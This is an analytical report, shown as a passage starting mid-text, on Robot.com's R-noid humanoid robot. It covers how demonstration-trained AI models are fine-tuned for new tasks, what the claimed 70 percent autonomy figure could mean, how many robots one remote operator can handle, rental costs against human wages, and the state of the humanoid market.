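Siemens installed extra lights and fixed the box and bin in place to keep the scene nearly the same every time. A restaurant counter changes as sunlight moves across it, staff push containers aside and the supplier sends a different bag. Robotics Center's *Robot Deployment Checklist*, a vendor's guide, warns that differences in lighting, background or the position of fixtures are likely to make a trained model perform worse, and advises retesting when they occur.

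The recordings may not cover a change at the customer's site. Suppose a restaurant has four kinds of bag, ten menu items and three typical lighting conditions. That makes 4 × 10 × 3 = 120 combinations, so 3,000 recordings provide an average of 25 for each. A fifth kind of bag adds 30 combinations with no recordings. If the new bag differs only in colour, the model will probably still work. If it is stiffer or has a handle that folds across the opening, the old way of opening bags may fail every time.

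A good general model can already pick up the ten items, so it doesn't need recordings of all 30 new combinations. A few dozen recordings of the new bag with some of the items might be enough. The customer still has to notice the change, tell Robot.com and perhaps do without the robot for a while. Restaurants that often change their packaging should ask who makes the new recordings and how long it takes.

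### Physical Intelligence's training service

In February 2026, Physical Intelligence complained that anyone with an idea for a robot had to write controllers, organise data and train models before starting on the application. To address this, it opened the beta of its Pi API, an interface that lets other companies' software use its own, on 13 October. A robot company uploads its recordings, starts fine-tuning on computers that Physical Intelligence manages, and then runs the resulting model through a hosted gateway, which receives the robot's camera images and sends back movements.

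The developer tests the model on the robot and uses the failures to decide what to record next. Siemens ran essentially the same loop by itself. The service removes the need for a computing cluster and specialists in model training, but someone still has to wear the headset to record demonstrations.

Physical Intelligence lists Robot.com and Formic among 14 companies it gave early access to find out whether the companies could improve their robots on their own. Robot.com isn't in a separate group of firms that worked more closely with Physical Intelligence, even though Chavez has mentioned custom models. The announcement contains no results for R-noid.

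Physical Intelligence gives few numbers for other companies. Almond, which builds a two-armed robot, spent four days improving a model for removing rough edges from spacers, which are parts used in the robot. Actor, one of the closer partners, has a wheel loader that fills a dump truck at a commercial site in Utah with nobody in the cab. Physical Intelligence doesn't give the success rate or the amount of data used for either task. It acknowledges that some early users had trouble with their network connections.

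钛媒体's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*, an October article from a Chinese business outlet, describes other drawbacks, including that developers must apply for access and that Physical Intelligence has published no prices. Gashero, an engineer interviewed for the article, warns that a robot company's recordings and failures are among its most valuable assets. If Physical Intelligence trained its general models on them, Robot.com's competitors would benefit too. The article also raises the question of who is responsible when a robot fails at its task, which a customer would want settled in the contract.

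### How much work a new task takes

Robot.com says that adding a task to R-noid "means extending the same system" rather than engineering a new robot. This is true of the most expensive parts. The body, cameras, navigation and general model can all stay the same when a robot that packs bags learns to fold napkins. A traditional packing machine usually can't switch to folding.

But adding a task can be a project in itself, with new recordings, training, tests and perhaps a different gripper. The installer also has to repeat the safety assessment. Engineers should retest the old tasks, because fine-tuning changes parameters that packing depends on and could make the robot worse at it. Siemens reduced that risk by retraining on all its factory recordings after every round, not just the newest ones.

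The effort therefore varies widely. The best available guides are Almond's four days and Siemens's two weeks on site, after earlier work in the laboratory, and the longer project still fell short of its target. Robot.com hasn't published a figure for a second task, but a buyer could reasonably expect it to take less than the original eight to twelve weeks, since the company already knows the site.

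### Will the need for demonstrations shrink?

Rudin doubts that the robotics industry can build general robots by collecting demonstrations. Language models could learn from decades of existing text, but people have to produce every robot demonstration. He estimates that the robot datasets are less than a hundred-thousandth the size of those used to train today's language and vision models. Workplaces also keep changing as shelves move and new packages arrive. If every variation needs a new demonstration, he argues, the problem grows faster than the workforce, and the workers might as well do the job themselves.

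Rudin's alternative is reinforcement learning in simulation, where a robot can practise millions of times without a person. Flexion sells this approach and recently raised $50 million to develop it. The two approaches overlap more than he suggests, since some of π0.7's training data already comes from reinforcement learning.

Physical Intelligence argues that a better general model needs fewer new recordings for each job. The strongest evidence is that π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of arms for which it had no laundry recordings. The company also says that the newest model in its service learns more from the same amount of data, but it sells the service and gives no measurements.

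Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* gives a more detached view, since Epoch is a research institute that doesn't sell robots. It describes broad training before specialisation as a bet shared by nearly all the leading developers of robot models, whatever their designs. It also notes that in language processing, adapting a general model overtook training a separate one for each task during the last decade. That precedent favours Physical Intelligence's approach, but language models had a huge archive of text to start from, as Rudin points out.

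How much operator time R-noid's recordings take depends on how often they need renewing. If a robot works 2,000 hours a year, the initial 83 hours of operator time equal only about 4 percent of that. Suppose each change in packaging then requires five hours of new data, which takes a little over eight hours to record. With one change a month, the operator spends 100 hours a year on recordings, or 5 percent of the robot's working time. With one a week, the total is over 430 hours, or 22 percent, and Rudin's objection becomes serious. Remote help during the shift would add to these hours.

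Rudin himself accepts demonstrations as a fair way to start on narrow, repetitive tasks in controlled settings. A packing line fits that description better than a restaurant does. In *Robot.com's CEO on automating the work that makes people quit*, the company reports Chavez's view that people will remain essential, partly because they train humanoids through teleoperation. That is reassuring for customers who worry about how their staff will react to robots, but continued teleoperation also means continuing labour costs.

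Robot.com is well placed to supply the missing evidence. With about a dozen R-noid customers by June, it could compare the hours of recordings the same task took at the first site and at the most recent one. A steep drop would support Physical Intelligence's view, while little change would support Rudin's.

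## How much of the work the robot does without help

Robot.com has given only one autonomy figure for R-noid, Chavez's expectation of about 70 percent. The Next Web reports it as a forecast for the first rollouts, while Hong gives it as the current level. Robot.com has not disclosed the basis for the figure, including any measurements.

*Robot.com Launches R-noid* leaves out the number and offers "autonomous on-site R-noid operation". Both descriptions can be true if "autonomous" means the model normally moves the arms and a person helps when it fails. But a buyer who read only the release could easily expect a robot that needs no help.

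### What 70 percent could mean

An autonomy rate is the share of work a robot does without human help, counted in either hours or tasks. An old Kiwibot blog post defines autonomy as performing a task without any human intervention. By that definition, an order that needs one short correction isn't autonomous, so the 70 percent would be a share of orders. But the post is about delivery robots, and Chavez may have meant something else.

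The difference is large. Suppose R-noid packs 100 orders and each takes one minute when all goes well:

| Meaning of "70 percent autonomy" | Human help per 100 orders | Share of time with help | Most robots per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot works alone 70% of the time | 30 minutes | 30% | 3.3 |
| 70 orders need no help, and 30 need a ten-second correction | 5 minutes | 5% | 20 |
| 70 orders need no help, and a person steers the robot through the other 30 at two minutes each | 60 minutes | 46% | 2.2 |

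The last column is 1 divided by the share of time the robot gets help. The third case takes longer overall, at 130 minutes, because steering a robot remotely is usually slower than letting a well-trained model work. An operator would do twelve times as much work in the third case as in the second, although Robot.com could truthfully advertise 70 percent autonomy in both.

### When several robots need help at once

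Those limits assume that the robots take turns needing help, which they won't. If three robots each need help 30 percent of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least two need it at any given moment is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

or about 22 percent. If each needs help only 5 percent of the time, the chance falls to 0.7 percent.

Even the 22 percent is optimistic for a single operator, because it assumes that every robot gets help immediately. In practice the second robot stays stuck until the operator has finished with the first, and meanwhile the third may get stuck too. A standard queueing model, in which the time between problems and the time to fix them both vary randomly, gives these results for one operator:

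| Help each robot needs | Robots | Time each robot spends waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 2 | 8% |
| 30% of the time | 3 | 18% |
| 5% of the time | 3 | 0.5% |
| 5% of the time | 10 | 3% |

If each robot needs help 30 percent of the time, one person can look after two reasonably well, but a third would cause long delays. At 5 percent, one person can manage ten.

Real robots also tend to have problems at the same time. If a supplier changes the paper bags, every robot that uses them may start to fail the same morning, and restaurants in the same time zone get their lunch orders at once. A shared team of operators can handle some of these problems. Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots* describes how Coco, a delivery-robot company, moves idle operators between robots and between countries.

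Staggering the work so that the hardest steps don't coincide could also help. Idiap's *Making skilled manufacturing workers more effective through the supervision of multiple robots* describes an experimental system in which one person corrects two robots doing the same job in parallel. The system was designed for manufacturing, but in a kitchen, too, a person can correct only one robot at a time.

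Robot.com has not published how many R-noids one operator serves. The robot directory chipsilicon lists five to ten robots per operator, which would work only if each robot needed help no more than 10 to 20 percent of the time. That figure deserves little weight, because the directory cites no source for it and describes the earlier R-noid, which had five-fingered hands.

### What a remote operator does

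Robot.com has not described an R-noid operator's screen or controls either. The best available comparison is Weave Robotics, a San Francisco company whose robots fold laundry. According to Sacra's *Weave's partial autonomy strategy*, a Weave operator has only the robot's camera feeds and diagnostic data. When the robot gets stuck on a garment in an odd position, the operator takes over for five to ten seconds and then lets the model continue.

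With R-noid, a bag might fold shut, and the operator would check the wrist camera, reopen the bag with one gripper and hand control back. Switching control can be fast, and Coco does it in less than 300 milliseconds. But the operator also needs a few seconds to work out what has gone wrong, so a ten-second correction may occupy someone for twenty.

Before anyone can intervene, somebody or something has to notice the problem. When the robot can't open a bag, the failure is easy to detect because the order stops moving. But if it packs the wrong sauce and carries on, the mistake may go unnoticed until the customer opens the order. A low number of interventions can mean that the robot works well or that nobody is checking the orders, so an autonomy rate is of little use without an error rate.

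A remote operator can't fix every problem. If a sandwich falls behind the counter or the bags run out, an employee on site has to deal with it. Robot.com hasn't disclosed whether it counts that work as human help in its 70 percent figure. Remote help also needs a working network. If π0.7 runs on a remote computer, as seems likely, one network failure would cut the robot off from both its model and its operator.

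Kiwibot's job advertisement *Robot Operations Technician* gives some idea of the human work around the company's robots. An apparent copy on FindRoles describes a position in San Francisco, five days a week. The technician monitors a robot throughout the day, reports faults, steers it through routines and training sessions, and labels and uploads the resulting data. The advertisement doesn't name the robot, and a technician at the company's own premises would probably do more testing than customer support.

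Chavez argues that Robot.com starts with an advantage because it already has this kind of organisation. In a Chinese account of his Business Insider interview, he lists operations, maintenance, teleoperation, a remote help desk and data systems, all of which the company built through its delivery business.

### Kiwibot's supervisors in Colombia

The delivery service used remote help from its early years. The Hustle's *Human-guided burrito bots raise questions about the future of robo-delivery*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported that workers in Colombia were operating the Berkeley robots, which looked autonomous.

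IPS News' *Kiwibot delivery robots head to San Jose* describes how the robots and their supervisors shared the work in 2020, when Chavez called the robots "semi autonomous". A robot could detect objects and steer around them. A supervisor, often in Colombia, set points along the route for the robot to follow and adjusted them when necessary. The supervisor also took direct control at every street crossing and when something went wrong. One person could monitor up to three robots.

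As with the crossings, a person's help can be a planned step, not only a response when the robot gets stuck. Robot.com could use R-noid the same way, with the model packing the bag and a person confirming each order before it leaves the counter. Under some definitions, every order would then count as non-autonomous, even if the check took two seconds.

The delivery robots later needed less help, according to the company. Kiwibot wrote in a blog post that they had already learned to stay in the middle of the pavement from one corner to the next, and that a new system made them self-sufficient in most of their operations. Robotics and Automation News (2021) reported plans for pilots in four US cities, each with up to ten robots and one human supervisor. That supervisor may have been a local attendant working alongside the remote team, so the plans don't establish that one person could now handle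 ten robots instead of three.

This history makes it plausible that Robot.com can reduce human help over time, but it is weaker evidence of how fast R-noid will improve. In its review of robot capabilities, Epoch AI points out that a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass. A delivery robot can also stop for a minute when it is uncertain without doing much harm, but a packing robot that stops during the lunch rush delays every order behind it.

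### Two live deployments with π0.6

The closest published evidence from real workplaces comes from Ultra and Weave, two other customers of Physical Intelligence. Both used π0.6, the model before π0.7. Physical Intelligence (2026) published the results in February, but Ultra and Weave each wrote the section on their own results, and all three companies benefit from good results.

Ultra makes robots that fit into existing warehouse workstations and pack online orders. A continuous video shows π0.6 packing real orders at a customer's site for a full shift "at 96.4% autonomy". Ultra doesn't define the percentage or give the length of the shift. Its chart of packing speed has no exact numbers, but RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) gives a rate of 165 items an hour, or about one every 22 seconds.

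At that rate, an eight-hour shift would produce 1,320 items. If the autonomy rate is a share of time, a person would help for about 17 minutes of the shift. If it is a share of items, about 48 would need help, which would take eight minutes at ten seconds each. Either way, one operator could serve many more robots than at 70 percent autonomy.

Ultra still needs its remote operators. It says they make sure orders are correct when the model has trouble, and that their corrections become training data for the next version. It also says π0.6 recovers from unusual situations more intelligently than earlier models, and that each new generation, from π0 to π0.5 to π0.6, significantly improved reliability and throughput. That is a reason to expect further improvement from π0.7, which came out after Ultra's account.

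Weave, which tested its robots at a San Francisco laundromat, defines autonomy more clearly, as the share of total time its robots work without help. RoboHorizon reports the result as 92 percent. The remaining 8 percent is nearly five minutes in every hour. If each correction takes ten seconds, an operator would still have to step in about 29 times an hour, or roughly every two minutes.

Weave also tested what happened when Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to pre-training, the broad training a model gets before it is fine-tuned for a particular job. The robot then had 42 percent fewer episodes in which it missed a grasp at least twice in a row, and needed 50 percent fewer interventions per load of laundry. Both versions were also fine-tuned, so these gains were in addition to any from fine-tuning. Ultra's throughput also rose when its data was added to pre-training.

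This suggests that Robot.com could need fewer operators if it shares R-noid recordings with Physical Intelligence, though competitors might also benefit from the data. It is unknown whether π0.7's pre-training included any R-noid data.

Both robots are quite different from R-noid. Electronics360's *US company launches laundry-folding home robot with monthly subscription* (2026) describes Weave's home model, Isaac 0, as a stationary machine with six joints in each arm and a single-joint torso. R-noid has more joints and a wheeled base. Parking in a slightly different place each time changes its cameras' view of the work, which adds another source of error.

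The most likely reason Robot.com expects only 70 percent from a newer model is that it has less experience than Ultra. Ultra had gone through three generations of models on one kind of job, while Chavez was talking about first rollouts across several kinds. Hong describes the strategy as starting at a practical level and improving as data accumulates. R-noid could plausibly reach 90 percent at a mature packing station, but no R-noid results yet show such an improvement.

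### Reliability, speed and new settings

Epoch AI's February 2026 review helps show which of R-noid's jobs are realistic. It rates warehouse picking as ready for normal production and, based on interviews with roboticists, estimates its reliability at above 99 percent, possibly 99.9 percent. One example is Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that handles items from books to bags of sweets and calls a person in the rare cases it can't manage. But Vulcan works in an area without people, which makes its job easier than R-noid's.

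Epoch AI rates cooking as early research, because robots have shown only parts of the job and people still do much of the preparation. A Restaurant Assistant that loads containers and packs bags is therefore much more credible today than one that prepares meals.

A long deployment doesn't by itself prove that a robot is autonomous. The review's closest match to a mobile robot working among people is a cleaning robot from Loki Robotics. Loki says it has run eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but that many unusual situations required teleoperation.

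Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, according to Epoch AI, which argues that long working days can compensate. But a robot working 20 hours can match a person's eight-hour shift only if it is at most two and a half times slower. One that is four times slower does as much in 20 hours as a person does in five. Long hours are useful in a warehouse that has a backlog to clear overnight, but not in a restaurant that has to pack lunch orders shortly before lunch.

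Epoch AI considers speed a smaller obstacle than transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without much retraining. Most demonstrations use robots that developers have tuned for one task in one setting. Robot.com trains the robot for each site, which partly avoids the problem, but the robot will probably need more human help for a while whenever the menu or packaging changes. An autonomy rate from a month without such changes could therefore overstate how much the robot usually does without help.

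### Newer results

Laundry companies have published some of the best results from long runs. Epoch AI reports that Dyna Robotics' robot folded more than 850 napkins in a 24-hour run, with a 99.4 percent success rate and no human intervention. It estimates the robot's speed at about 60 percent of a person's. That looks generous, since 850 napkins in 24 hours is one every 102 seconds, which would mean a person needs about a minute per napkin. According to heise online, Dyna's robots run for up to 16 hours a day in regular service at hotels and laundries.

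This autumn, the French company Gobano Robotics reported an even more relevant test, which measured both accuracy and speed at a working laundry. According to *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026), the robot folded white towels for 18 hours with a 99.5 percent success rate and 68 percent of a human worker's throughput. Gobano says the robot can recognise and correct its own mistakes, which would reduce the need for a remote operator.

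These results are encouraging for R-noid's Folder, but in both long runs the robot handled only one kind of uniform item, and Gobano built its machine specifically for that task. Switching between items, such as towels in the morning and lunch bags in the afternoon, is harder.

In an endurance test in May, three of Figure AI's humanoids sorted packages for 200 hours without a hardware failure, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. They had to find each barcode and turn the package barcode-side down. The result doesn't show how many packages they turned the wrong way, but it does show that humanoid hardware can survive more than a week of repetitive work, which is important for R-noid because it has many joints.

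Evidence from a paying customer is rarer. Fortune (2026) reports that after Nomagic, which makes warehouse picking robots, introduced a VLA, its robots got stuck and called for help about half as often. The first customer to use the new model was Brack.Alltron, a large Swiss online retailer. Its founder, Roland Brack, says the robots now work autonomous night and Sunday shifts. A VLA should produce this kind of result in R-noid's market, but Robot.com has not yet published a comparable statement from an R-noid customer.

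### Measurements a buyer would need

Robot.com has published very little about R-noid's performance at work:

| Measurement | Why it matters | Published for R-noid |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy rate, by time and by task | Shows how much work people still do | An expected 70 percent, basis undisclosed |
| Interventions per hour and their average length | Determines how many operators a fleet needs | No |
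| Waiting time before help arrives | Shows how long orders are held up | No |
| Robots per operator | Shows whether remote help can be shared widely | No figure from Robot.com |
| Correct orders, with and without help | Reveals mistakes that nobody noticed | No |
| Throughput, compared with a worker | Shows whether the robot can keep up | No |
| Help from staff on site | Remote logs may leave it out | No |
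| Working hours lost to faults and charging | Shows how often a person must fill in | Battery life only |
| Collisions and emergency stops | Shows how safely it works near people | No |
| Results after a change of menu or packaging | Tests transfer to new objects | No |

For a customer, the most useful measure may be the human time spent per 100 correct orders. Suppose 30 orders need a ten-second correction and two go out wrong, each of which takes an employee a minute to fix, for a total of seven minutes. If a person would need 100 minutes to pack the same orders by hand, the robot saves a lot of work even though its autonomy rate by task is only 70 percent. But if the robot also takes 100 minutes and needs help for 30 percent of that time, the total is at least 30 minutes, and more if an operator has to watch it between problems.

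Robot.com could use a few weeks of logs and staff records from Harbor Links, where R-noid already packs real orders, to calculate how much of the work the robot does without help. The sample should include every order, including those from the busiest hours, when the staff most need the robot to work by itself. An average over quiet afternoons would leave those hours out.

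## Prices, labour costs and the market

Robot.com has not published a rental fee for R-noid. The only public price is $19,000, which Humanoid.Guide lists in an entry it marks as unverified. The entry describes the earlier version of R-noid, so the price probably doesn't apply to the current one even if it was once correct. It is also a purchase price, and Robot.com's customers rent the robot.

### Prices of comparable robots

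Digit, a two-legged robot that moves bins in warehouses, has the best-documented price of any humanoid at work, because its maker, Agility Robotics, had to disclose its terms to the US securities regulator before listing on the stock market. Crowe (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that customers can rent a Digit with software and maintenance included, or buy it and pay for those separately. In *Agility Robotics*, an investor's analysis of the same filing, Sankar (2026) found that one of Agility's own investors had bought five robots at $210,000 each, close to the list price.

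Home robots are far cheaper. Neo, a humanoid from 1X, costs $20,000 (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). Weave's new home robot, Isaac 1, costs $8,000, and PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* attributes the difference to its wheels. In warehouses, mobile robots from Locus Robotics cost about $2,000 a month each, according to Sacra's *CapEx to OpEx Robot Rental Model*, and Live in the Future lists a picking robot from Brightpick at $1,900 a month.

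| Robot | Work | Monthly rent | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Moving bins | $8,500, plus $25,000 for deployment | About $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year |
| Neo | Household chores | $499, for at least six months | $20,000 |
| Isaac 1 | Folding laundry at home | $449 | $7,999 |
| Locus robots | Helping staff fill warehouse orders | About $2,000 | Not given |
| Brightpick robot | Warehouse picking | $1,900 | Not given |

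R-noid's fee is probably between those of the warehouse robots and Digit. A fee of $500 a month is hard to believe because Robot.com has to collect data at each site and provide remote help. But R-noid has no legs and lifts only 4 kg per arm, so few customers would pay as much for it as for Digit.

### What an hour of the robot's work costs

The fee alone doesn't tell a restaurant whether the robot is cheaper than a person, because the robot works more slowly and sometimes needs an operator. A simple model combines these costs:

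cost per human-equivalent hour = (*F*/*H* + *s* × *w*)/*r*

A human-equivalent hour is the amount of work a person gets done in an hour.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| *F* | Monthly fee | $3,000 |
| *H* | Hours the robot works per month | 400 |
| *s* | Share of that time with a remote operator | 0.3 |
| *w* | Operator's cost per hour | $12 |
| *r* | Robot's speed relative to a person | 0.5 |

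These values are assumptions, not Robot.com's figures. The 0.3 follows from Chavez's figure of 70 percent autonomy only if he meant 70 percent of the time. The $12 is based on using operators in a country with lower wages than the US, such as Colombia, where Kiwibot's supervisors worked. MERICS's *UBTech* reports that in January the Chinese manufacturer UBTech rated its Walker S2 humanoid as at most half as efficient as a human worker, so half speed is a fairly generous assumption for a new robot.

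With these values, an hour of the robot's time costs $7.50 in fees and $3.60 in remote help, for a total of $11.10. At half a person's speed, the robot needs two hours to do an hour of human work, which costs $22.20. At a third of a person's speed, the same work costs $33.30.

The median hand packer in the US earns $17.44 an hour, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 53-7064.00*, which uses official data for 2025. For food preparation workers, O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 35-2021.00* gives $16.98. Employers also pay for benefits and payroll taxes, and wages make up 69.9 percent of what private employers spend on labour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). The packer therefore costs about 17.44/0.699 = $24.95 an hour and the kitchen worker about $24.30. These figures may be slightly too high, because low-paid jobs often come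 with fewer benefits. Sankar's estimate for warehouse labourers, who earn a little more, is $24 to $28.

At half human speed, R-noid would be about 11 percent cheaper than a packer, but at a third of human speed it would be a third more expensive. The savings also depend on local wages. A tenth of packers earn $13.41 an hour or less, which comes to about $19 with benefits, and where wages are that low the robot wouldn't save money even at half speed.

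The result is very sensitive to how the customer uses the robot:

| Change from the assumed values | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $22.20 |
| Remote help only 5% of the time | $16.20 |
| 68% of human speed, as in Gobano's towel test | $16.32 |
| Operator in the US at $25 an hour | $30.00 |
| One shift, five days a week (173 hours a month) | $41.88 |
| Digit's fee of $8,500 | $49.70 |
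| Three hours a day (90 hours a month) | $73.87 |

Working hours have the largest effect because the customer pays the fee whether the robot is busy or not. A food factory with two shifts could plausibly reach 400 hours a month, or about 13 hours a day. For a restaurant that needs a packer only for the lunch rush, the robot would cost about three times as much as a person. Restaurants are one of Robot.com's main target markets, so the company would have to charge them less or find other work for the robot between meals.

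The battery also limits the R-noid's working hours. A robot that moves around all day and needs two hours to recharge can work at most about 440 hours a month, so it would have to run almost around the clock to reach 400.

Digit has the same problem. Sankar calculates that it costs the same as warehouse labour if it works roughly 300 to 350 hours a month, or two shifts, and about $49 an hour if it works a single shift. He implicitly assumes that Digit works as fast as a person. At half that speed, it would have to work about 650 of the 730 hours in a month to match the cost of labour.

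Solving the model for the fee gives the most a customer should pay. If *W* is the cost of a worker, the break-even fee is

*F* = *H* × (*r* × *W* − *s* × *w*)

Replacing the work of a packer paid $24.95 an hour would save $3,550 a month if the robot worked at half human speed and about $1,890 at a third, after the remote operator's cost but before the robot's price. Below about 14 percent of human speed, the robot would lose money because the remote operator alone would cost more than paying the packer for the same work.

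The model leaves out several costs. If Robot.com charged $25,000 for deployment, as Agility does, a three-year contract would add $3.47 to each human-equivalent hour, more than cancelling the saving at half speed. Staff also spend time refilling supplies and correcting wrong orders. But the $3,000 monthly fee may already include remote help. Robot.com would then pay the operators from that fee, and the customer's cost would fall to $15 per human-equivalent hour.

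Some forecasts are much more optimistic. *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), by the management consultancy Roland Berger, projects that advanced humanoids will cost $20,000 to $30,000 each, including training, and about $2 an hour to operate. The purchase price of a $25,000 robot works out to $2 an hour if it lasts 12,500 hours. But if the robot worked autonomously 70 percent of the time, remote help alone would cost $3.60 an hour, so the forecast is realistic only for robots that rarely need a person.

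### Robot.com's figures on staff shortages

Robot.com argues that its customers can't keep people in these jobs anyway. Besides the figures on restaurant turnover and warehouse tenure, *Robot.com Launches R-noid* states that more than 67 percent of hotel operators have critical staffing gaps in both housekeeping and laundry. The release doesn't name the survey, give its year or define "critical". None of the three figures has a source, so they are marketing claims and can't be treated as evidence.

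According to Wagedex's *Packers and Packagers, Hand*, which republishes government statistics, the median pay of hand packers rose by 40 percent between May 2019 and May 2025, compared with 24.5 percent for the typical occupation. This is some independent evidence that these jobs are hard to fill, because employers usually raise pay faster than average when they struggle to hire. Higher minimum wages could also explain part of the increase.

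Even if the turnover figure is right, it changes the cost comparison only a little. At 130 percent turnover, a restaurant with 20 positions hires 26 people a year, and the average worker stays about nine months. Live in the Future allows $5,000 a year per warehouse worker for insurance, training and turnover combined, or $2.50 per hour worked. That would raise the hourly cost of a packer from $24.95 to $27.45, still well below the robot's $33.30 when it works at a third of human speed. Turnover matters more when nobody applies for the open jobs, because the restaurant then loses orders.

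### Effects on workers

Chavez says in the launch release that the future of work "isn't fewer people" but people freed from the most exhausting parts of their jobs. The release also advertises that "R-noid never resigns", which is an argument for filling a position with a robot. According to The Next Web, Chavez told reporters that the near-term goal was to prepare businesses for robots and make workers more satisfied.

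At Harbor Links, R-noid packs orders alongside the staff, who can spend the time saved serving golfers. But a customer who pays $3,000 a month has to recover that money, either by selling more or by paying for fewer hours of work. A restaurant with a steady number of orders can only cut hours.

High turnover also lets an employer cut jobs without dismissing anyone. With 26 departures a year, the 20-position restaurant loses someone every two weeks on average, so it could use the robot instead of replacing the next person who leaves. That would leave one fewer job for applicants. Chavez's claim is therefore easier to believe about a customer's current staff than about the people it would otherwise have hired.

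Government projections show modest declines in these jobs. In *Food Preparation Workers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment in that occupation will fall by 3 percent between 2024 and 2034, or about 31,000 jobs out of 900,000. Wagedex lists a projected 5.4 percent fall for hand packers by 2034. Neither projection isolates the effect of humanoids, and employment could fall further than projected if robots become cheaper or better.

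Some of the work would move to remote operators. To replace ten hours of human packing at half speed, R-noid has to work for 20 hours. If it needs help 30 percent of the time, an operator works for six hours. If R-noid packs at a third of human speed, it needs 30 hours and the operator works for nine. On these assumptions, much of the saving comes from replacing a packer in the US with a lower-paid operator abroad. Operators could have better jobs than packers, since they sit down and avoid the heat of a kitchen, but Robot.com hasn't published their pay or conditions.

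The case that robots bring relief is strongest for work that few people want, such as the night and Sunday shifts that Nomagic's robots cover for Brack.Alltron in Switzerland. R-noid could take on such work in hotel laundries. So far there are fewer than 40 robots, not enough to affect employment beyond the sites that use them.

### Alternatives for a customer

A warehouse that only needs order packing could choose Ultra's robots, which also run on Physical Intelligence's models, so R-noid has no exclusive advantage in software. R-noid has a mobile base, and Robot.com promises that it can learn other tasks. These features are worth paying for only if the customer has a second job for the robot. A restaurant might need it to pack lunches and fold napkins, for example. A packing station that is busy all day has no second job for it.

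Agility's Digit is the better choice for heavy bins. Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites, while Robot.com has disclosed more customers for R-noid but no operating hours. Agility's finances show how small this market still is. Crowe reports that the company had $1.8 million in sales and a $140 million operating loss in 2025. According to Sankar, all of its rental income that year was included in the $213,349 it reported for services, a sum that would rent one robot for about 25 months at the current fee. Agility's big order, worth more than $300 million, is from a single customer that will rent 1,000 robots for three years and receive rights to Agility shares as the robots enter service.

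In hospitals, R-noid would compete with Diligent Robotics' Moxi, a wheeled robot with one arm that fetches medicines and supplies. Moxi makes deliveries, as Robot.com's delivery robots do. R-noid has two arms and could in principle prepare the supplies too, but Robot.com has not named any hospital that uses it.

Genesis AI is trying to compete by making everything itself. *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning* (Voss, 2026) describes a system that includes human-sized robotic hands, a glove for recording demonstrations, the company's own AI model and simulator, and a robot called Eno. Investors valued the company at $3.5 billion in November. If an operator can wear the glove and do the task by hand, Genesis may collect recordings faster and capture touch better than Robot.com does through a VR headset. Robot.com's advantage is that it already has paying customers for its delivery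 robots and staff who maintain machines in public places.

Conventional automation is often the toughest competitor. Live in the Future estimates that the Brightpick robot costs $0.035 per item, against $0.53 per bin for a humanoid like Digit and $0.60 for a person. The comparison is rough because picking an item and moving a bin are different tasks. The calculation also assumes that the Brightpick robot runs every hour of the year and that the humanoid is a third faster than a person. At half a person's speed, the humanoid would cost $1.40 per bin. But even at five times the estimate, the Brightpick robot would be much cheaper.

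Specialised machines are worth buying only if there is enough identical work for them, and installing them sometimes means rebuilding the warehouse. Sacra puts the upfront cost of a traditional warehouse automation project at $5 million to $10 million. A golf course or a small food factory can't afford that, and its work changes too often for specialised machines. R-noid's best market is probably places with too little volume to justify fixed machinery but enough hours of work to keep a rented robot busy.

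Very large companies may not need a supplier like Robot.com. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reported on 5 December that Amazon had built a 62-billion-parameter AI model for robots that was already running on 500 of them.

### How many humanoids companies ship

Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Two Chinese companies led the market: AGIBOT shipped around 9,700 and Unitree more than 7,000. The top five suppliers together had 86 percent of the market. Even if Robot.com had delivered all its R-noids in those six months, its share would have been below 0.2 percent.

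More than 60 percent of those robots went into entertainment, research or producing training data, which is quite different from R-noid's work. Guiding customers and similar services accounted for about 19 percent, manufacturing for 13 percent, and warehousing and logistics for only 5 percent, or roughly 1,100 robots. The market for humanoids that pick and pack is therefore much smaller than the total.

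Global humanoid robot shipments exceeded 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the year's total above 38,000, according to Counterpoint figures reported by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti in *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Counterpoint's August forecast of more than 50,000 for 2026 therefore looks achievable. HumanoidMegaHub reports that AGIBOT's share fell from 43 to 28.8 percent and that theme parks, shops and public venues drove most of the growth. That growth is encouraging for R-noid's Host, but it also means the Host faces the most competition.

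Organisations differ on how many humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of the year. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, while a Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese suppliers alone shipped over 30,000. Different definitions of a humanoid could explain part of the gap.

Chinese companies also sell robots much like R-noid. Galbot shipped over 1,100 humanoids in the first half of the year, and in January it launched a two-armed wheeled model for factories and logistics. AGIBOT has a rental service called Sharebot. The FCC's July restrictions may keep new Chinese models out of the US, which would protect Robot.com from competing with them unless R-noid's own body comes from China.

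### Robot.com's finances

Robot.com's investors include the venture-capital firm Headline, Sodexo's venture fund and the SkyDeck Fund of the University of California, Berkeley, according to The Next Web. The launch release gives no revenue or profit figures. In its legal notice, the company says that "we will likely need more financial resources". Such notices are partly a legal precaution, but Robot.com gives a shortage of money as a reason its predictions might not come true, and customers who plan to rely on a rented robot for years should take this seriously.

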